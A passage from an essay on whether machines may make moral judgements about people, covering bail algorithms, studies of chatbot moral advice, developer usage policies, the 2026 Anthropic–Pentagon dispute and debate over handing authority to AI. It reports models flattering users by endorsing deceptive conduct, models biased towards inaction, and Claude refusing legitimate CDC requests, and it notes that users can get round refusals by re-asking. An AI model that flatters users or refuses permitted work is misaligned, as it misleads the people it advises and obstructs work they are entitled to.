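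A court could reduce the first group's false-alarm rate to 10% by relabelling 450 of its 600 high-risk members, chosen at random, as low risk. That would spare 180 harmless people, but the other 270 would reoffend. A low-risk label would also stop meaning the same thing for both groups, because 36% of the first group's low-risk members would now reoffend, compared with 10% of the second's. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no program can have both the same error rates and the same meaning for its labels across the two groups.

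The program in the table is right about 78% of people. A court can't work out from that figure whether to prefer equal calibration or equal rates of false alarms, or how many harmless people it may jail to prevent one crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing the cut-off between high and low risk is a moral question too. In Dane County, the judge's decisions were better than decisions based on the score alone if demanding bail needlessly is at least as bad as failing to demand it from someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. Someone who thinks the violent crime is far worse can't be sure which decisions were better.

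The data can also be unfair because researchers can't observe every crime, so they usually count arrests or convictions instead. Heavier policing can therefore make a group look riskier than it is. Extra checks on a group of benefit claimants can have the same effect.

A judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe faces the same arithmetic, and nobody can make her publish a table of her errors by race, so none of this is in itself a reason to prefer human judges. COMPAS may not be worth defending, though. *Psychological AI* says it predicts no better than inexperienced online workers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reply that, unlike judges, the workers in that experiment learned after each case whether they had been right, and that people did considerably worse in experiments without such feedback.

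### Prediction and moral judgement

Bail decisions suit machines unusually well because the law requires judges to consider little besides risk. Even so, if a program estimates that a man has a 30% chance of missing court, somebody still has to decide whether that risk justifies jailing him when he hasn't been convicted of anything.

Moral judgement plays a larger part in sentencing. A judge may consider how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but she also has to decide what he deserves for the one he committed. If he commits no more crimes after four years in prison, that doesn't show the sentence was just. Sentencing is fuzzy in Moor's sense, so no study could find a machine 20% more accurate than judges without first assuming some standard for what offenders deserve.

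People can easily pass off an answer to the factual question as an answer to the moral one. *Judging facts, judging norms* gives the example of courts, where judges use predictions about reoffending to reach moral judgements about bail and sentencing. Its experiments tested a simpler version of the problem, with rules such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats. Some people said only whether the dog in a picture looked aggressive, while others said whether it broke the rule. The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. A program that learned from factual answers would therefore be harsher than the people whose judgement it was meant to copy.

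A defender of the rule could accept all the evidence about bail and reserve only the moral part of the decision for people. Legislators would decide how much risk justifies jail, and a machine would work out who exceeds it. This would bring much of the benefit that Kleinberg and colleagues found. But the bank used the same arrangement with the woman who had a score of 590, and nobody considered her case.

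Defenders of the judgement clause as it stands have to say that individual consideration by a person is worth some extra mistakes. Susienka more or less accepts this. The position would be stronger if its defenders said how many extra mistakes they would accept.

### What people accept

Many people seem to dislike machine judgement even when it turns out well. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred that machines not make moral decisions in all four fields, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The aversion remained when the decisions had good outcomes. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce it by limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and stressing its expertise. Some of these steps showed promise,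 but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

People hold machines to a different standard from humans, though, not just a stricter one. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz described a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone switched it to a side track, where it would kill one. Depending on the version, a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI system had to decide whether to switch it. Earlier experiments had found that people blamed a human more for switching the train but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. The new experiments found this difference for a robot drawn to look mechanical, but not for one drawn to look human.

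Malle and colleagues returned to the question in *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants in the United States and Japan. They found that people apply broadly similar norms to humans and robots. One difference in blame held up well: people blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. This may be because they sympathise with a person who can't bring himself to do it, though the evidence for this was mixed.

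So people may object to giving a machine a life-and-death choice, but still expect it to save the larger number once it has one. A rule that would have the machine do nothing would conflict with that expectation.

Hiding the source can also change people's reactions. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations written by people with those written by the language model GPT-4, without saying which was which. Participants rated the model's evaluations as better on most measures. But they were rating short texts, and people who admire a machine's reasoning may still not want it to sentence them.

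These experiments can't show whether the aversion is justified. If people reject machine judges because they think machines have no minds, a more lifelike voice might reduce the aversion without making the machine better at judging. The aversion still matters in practice because a court needs people to accept its decisions, but it is a weaker reason for giving an individual defendant a worse decision.

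### Weaker rules

Some weaker rules would keep part of the benefit, such as one that lets a machine release defendants but never jail them. In Dane County, the judge decided 943 cases without seeing the score, and in 89 of them set cash bail although the score recommended release without it. This rule would have released those 89 people without cash bail, and the 195 whom the judge released against the score's recommendation would have stayed free.

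The rule has a drawback, since some of the 89 might have missed court. It would also achieve only part of the gain in New York, where the program offset the risk of releasing more people by jailing some high-risk defendants whom judges had released.

Another approach is to replace human decisions only where people make systematic mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis of the New York data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges made such mistakes about risk. Using a program's decisions only in those situations improved the results, while the benefit of replacing every decision depended on how one weighs crime against jailing. A court could similarly let its most skilled judges override the score freely and make the others justify each override. But it would need a reliable record of every judge's performance, which judges would probably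 resist.

The person affected could also choose who decides. This works well for a patient with an undiagnosed illness, because she bears most of the consequences. A hospital can tell her how often its doctors and its program have been right on similar cases, and she can decide how much a human diagnosis matters to her. Somebody else has to choose for a small child or an unconscious patient, but doctors already deal with that problem when they ask for consent to surgery.

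Letting people choose between a human and a machine is less attractive when others bear the risk. Suppose a judge and a program would each release 70 of 100 defendants, but only 55 of these are the same people. If every defendant can pick whichever would release him, the court will release 85. A good lawyer could often help her client do this by running the program before he chose. The court could try to prevent this by making defendants choose before anyone calculates a score, but the lawyer may know the formula and calculate the score herself. A victim might also ask why the defendant gets to choose and she doesn't.

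## General-purpose AI models as judges of people

A bail program does one job, so a court can test it on old cases before relying on it, but the AI models behind chatbots respond to requests of all kinds. The same model may tell a woman whether her sister owes her an apology, rank 40 job applicants for a manager, and refuse to tell a man how much of a drug would be fatal. Each of these tasks can involve judging somebody, and nobody has sorted them beforehand into trivial and serious judgements.

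Many of the laws on serious decisions depend on someone doing that sorting. Under the EU's AI Act, a recruitment program is high-risk because its maker intends it for recruitment, but the maker of a chatbot may intend it for almost anything. The Act partly addresses this by giving the maker's duties to any organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Once those duties take effect, the manager with the 40 CVs may make his company subject to them without knowing they exist.

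AI agents make the sorting harder, because a judgement can come up in the middle of a task. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to clear his inbox, and one email is from a tenant who says her rent is late because her employer hasn't paid her. The agent might send a sympathetic reply or start eviction paperwork. Either way, it may have decided whether to believe her, though the landlord only meant to delegate his email. Greene raised this worry when he asked how anyone could delegate anything without delegating everything.

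*MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas for testing models, separates two roles. In some scenarios a person asks the model for advice, for example about a friend who has cooked an unappealing meal. In others the model has to act by itself, as when a research agent has a chance to prioritise scarce medicine for sick children. The proposed rule makes a similar distinction, since it lets machines advise. But a chatbot with access to a woman's email can go from advising to acting in one conversation, if she first asks what it thinks of her sister and then tells it to deal with her sister.

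### Advice that people admire

Researchers have found that many people think highly of these models' moral advice. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to the summary in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), participants judged the model's moral reasoning slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than Appiah's.

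Appiah's readers might simply prefer the way a chatbot writes. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, to try to rule this out. The study used 20 dilemmas from his column and extended the earlier findings to people with experience of ethical decisions.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2025, after giving several models 22 dilemmas and comparing the answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, but they had a stronger bias towards inaction when someone could prevent a greater harm by breaking a moral rule.

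In a second experiment, the researchers worded questions about the same choices in opposite ways. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording. Both biases also appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. By comparing versions of the same models, the researchers traced the biases to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

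Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot with a bias towards "no" whether they should report a colleague who cheats on his expenses, and it tells 70 of them no. If the same people had asked whether they should keep quiet, it would also have told 70 of them no. At least 40 of them would therefore get contradictory advice depending on which question they asked.

A bias towards answering "no" is worse when a machine makes the decision. An official may get a "no" from a general-purpose model both to "Should we keep paying this claimant?" and to "Should we stop paying her?" Whoever wrote the question would then have settled the case, probably without realising it.

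Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to even smaller changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld, which counts against favourable and unfavourable findings alike. All of these experiments used models that are now old, so current ones may have different or weaker biases.

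Removing a bias isn't enough to make a model a good judge, however. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues this about decisions in general. For example, a coin flip has no bias towards inaction, but it is a bad way to make moral decisions. Consistency isn't enough either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' rankings are transitive: a model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness should also rank honesty above fairness. Researchers can check this without agreeing on the right ranking, but a bad ranking could also pass, such as one that always puts loyalty to friends above the truth.

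### Rated wise, judging badly

People who rate advice have no correct answer to check it against, so they can only rate how good it seems, which can mislead. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more.

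A reader who sees one answer at a time also can't notice inconsistency. Each of the chatbot's replies about the dishonest colleague might be thoughtful and kind, but the people asking for advice never compare them, so they don't see that the replies conflict. Courts compare cases through appeals and precedents partly to catch such inconsistency.

Advice also differs from judgement in being optional for the person who receives it. Someone who writes to a newspaper columnist chose to ask and can ignore the answer, whereas a benefit claimant may not have asked for any judgement and can't ignore it. The woman who asks a chatbot about her sister gives only her own side of the quarrel, and the sister may never learn that a machine found her in the wrong. Hearing only one side is tolerable in a family argument, but it would be unacceptable in a tribunal, even if the rulings sounded wise.

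In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that participants preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to people's, and warned that people might uncritically accept harmful guidance. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes one response, proposals for programs that question users about their assumptions and leave the verdict to them. Such a program would fit the rule well, though a user in a hurry may just want to be told who was right.

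It is also unclear whose morality a machine should apply. The Andersons' medical ethics program, MedEthEx, learned from the verdicts of one ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated one person's advice. A general-purpose model learns from the writing of millions of people who disagree, and then its developer trains it to favour some kinds of answer. If thousands of employers and agencies use the same model, the developer's choices will affect far more people than any one judge's opinions.

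### What developers forbid

Some of the developers' own rules resemble the judgement clause. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. It covers law enforcement, which the laws in California and Colorado leave out, as well as employment, housing, credit and essential government services. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain decisions about individuals before they become final, in fields such as law, healthcare and employment. But this requirement applies only where the model's output reaches consumers, so it may not cover a company ranking its own job applicants.

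These policies rely on human review, but the kind the former Cigna doctor described, with 50 refusals in ten seconds, might technically satisfy them. They are also contracts between a developer and its customers, so a rejected applicant would usually have no right to enforce them.

The constitution that Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, takes almost the opposite approach from the judgement clause. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone make biological weapons, but it mostly explains the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have and relies on the model to apply them. It doesn't forbid serious judgements about people. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants a machine that would refuse even if the army had loosened its rules, which Arkin's ethical governor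 could not do.

A machine that can refuse an immoral order can also refuse a proper one, so Anthropic's constitution puts safety first when Claude's aims conflict. This means Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because its values may be flawed in ways nobody has noticed. Anthropic thus lets Claude make moral judgements as long as people can correct it, which is closer to meaningful human control than to the rule barring machines from such judgements.

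Claude usually can't check who is writing, so its constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. The man who asked about a fatal dose may be a nurse, a novelist or somebody planning a murder. With this method, Claude doesn't have to judge his character, and the constitution also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. But if he is a nurse, he can complain, much like the woman with a score of 590, that the answer depends on what other people might do. A refusal usually does him little harm, since he can look the dose up elsewhere. The harm would be serious if the developer closed his account or reported him to the police.

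### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

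On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later thought these threats hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk.

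The Department argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". One of his officials, Emil Michael, said in court papers that the company's leaders had suggested the Department phone them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Even if they meant this as a concession, a commander under missile attack would hardly have time to call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects for similar reasons to suppliers reserving control over lawful military uses.

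The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also denied that it wanted what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that it didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "involvement" could mean as little as launching the weapon, and American policy lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. So "all lawful uses" could include some uses that the lethal clause forbids.

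Anthropic objected mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. In the month of the ultimatum, he also told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. So Anthropic wasn't defending the lethal clause, and its objection, like Sharkey's argument about robots and moral competence, would weaken as the machines improved.

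The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The judge added that the Department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude. The case concerned a different law on risky suppliers, so it didn't overturn the California ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge in the majority had called Claude "a fundamental black box", and the other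 had called it unpredictable. They cited this unpredictability in favour of letting the Department exclude Claude altogether, while Anthropic cited it to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. By September, the Department was already preparing to move its classified work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by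 October*).

None of these rulings settles whether a machine may decide to kill. The Department is right that an elected government has a better claim than a company to make that decision for a country. But that doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for a use it considers reckless, or entitle the government to ruin it for refusing. A supplier's refusal, however, keeps only its own product out of a weapon. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

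### What a supplier can see

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits technically even if the Department had accepted them. The California ruling describes the restrictions on military use as purely contractual. Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. The military version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything.

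Anthropic can, by contrast, detect some harmful activity on the public version as it happens and sometimes intervene. Developers can therefore enforce their rules more easily on a teenager using a chatbot than on an army. This is largely because military operations are secret, and no government would let a company watch them. As a result, developers have the least control over military use, where the lethal clause matters most.

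A developer does have some influence before delivery, because it can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Such refusals affect users whatever their contract allows, and here they hindered the agency even though it had good reasons for asking. A determined user can also often get round them. In the experiments behind *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to answer a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. The models answered when the researchers then asked them to pick one of the options.

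Even a developer that saw every prompt couldn't tell whether a person had properly reviewed the model's output. Suppose the manager asks for a ranking of his 40 applicants. The developer could see the request and the ranking, but not whether he then read all 40 applications or invited the top five without looking at the rest. Only the first complies with a policy requiring human review, but the conversation is the same in both cases. SCHUFA had the same difficulty when its legal position depended on what banks did with its scores. If a developer releases a model publicly, anyone can also download it and run it where the developer can't see any of the prompts.

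Usage policies are therefore useful mainly as a warning to honest customers and as grounds for dropping dishonest ones who get caught. Regulators can demand an employer's hiring records, but developers normally can't.

### Completing a task and governing people

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies argued publicly about handing much more authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. She also cited Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

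Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and later called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

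Amodei mainly complained that Axios had confused an AI governing society with an AI completing a task from start to finish. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that letting AI do more of this work is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". This could explain his February remark about life-critical cases if he was thinking of cars and medicine.

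The distinction works for his examples, because a program that designs a drug has no authority over anybody. It works much less well for the decisions that the judgement clause covers. Setting bail for one defendant is a task with a beginning and an end, but it also exercises the state's power over a person who hasn't agreed to it. Refusing a benefit or a visa is similar. A government could hand over thousands of such tasks, each with a sensible case for automation, until machines did most of the governing that ordinary people encounter, even though Parliament still passed the laws and nobody had voted for a handover.

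Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. His reason for keeping humans in charge applies however accurate machines become, so it goes further than Anthropic's argument about weapons. But a legislature could legitimately vote to let a program set bail, which Amodei's principle would permit even though the judgement clause forbids it. Wang's and Altman's statements don't settle such cases either, because someone can oppose handing society to AI and still sell software that rejects job applicants.

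Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, joined the argument on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
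- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that builds its own successors without human direction. His proposal suits that danger, because if people lost control of such a system, they couldn't correct any other mistake. It does much less for someone a machine has judged. Robodebt, for example, did what the Australian government wanted, and ministers could have switched it off at any time in the four years it ran.
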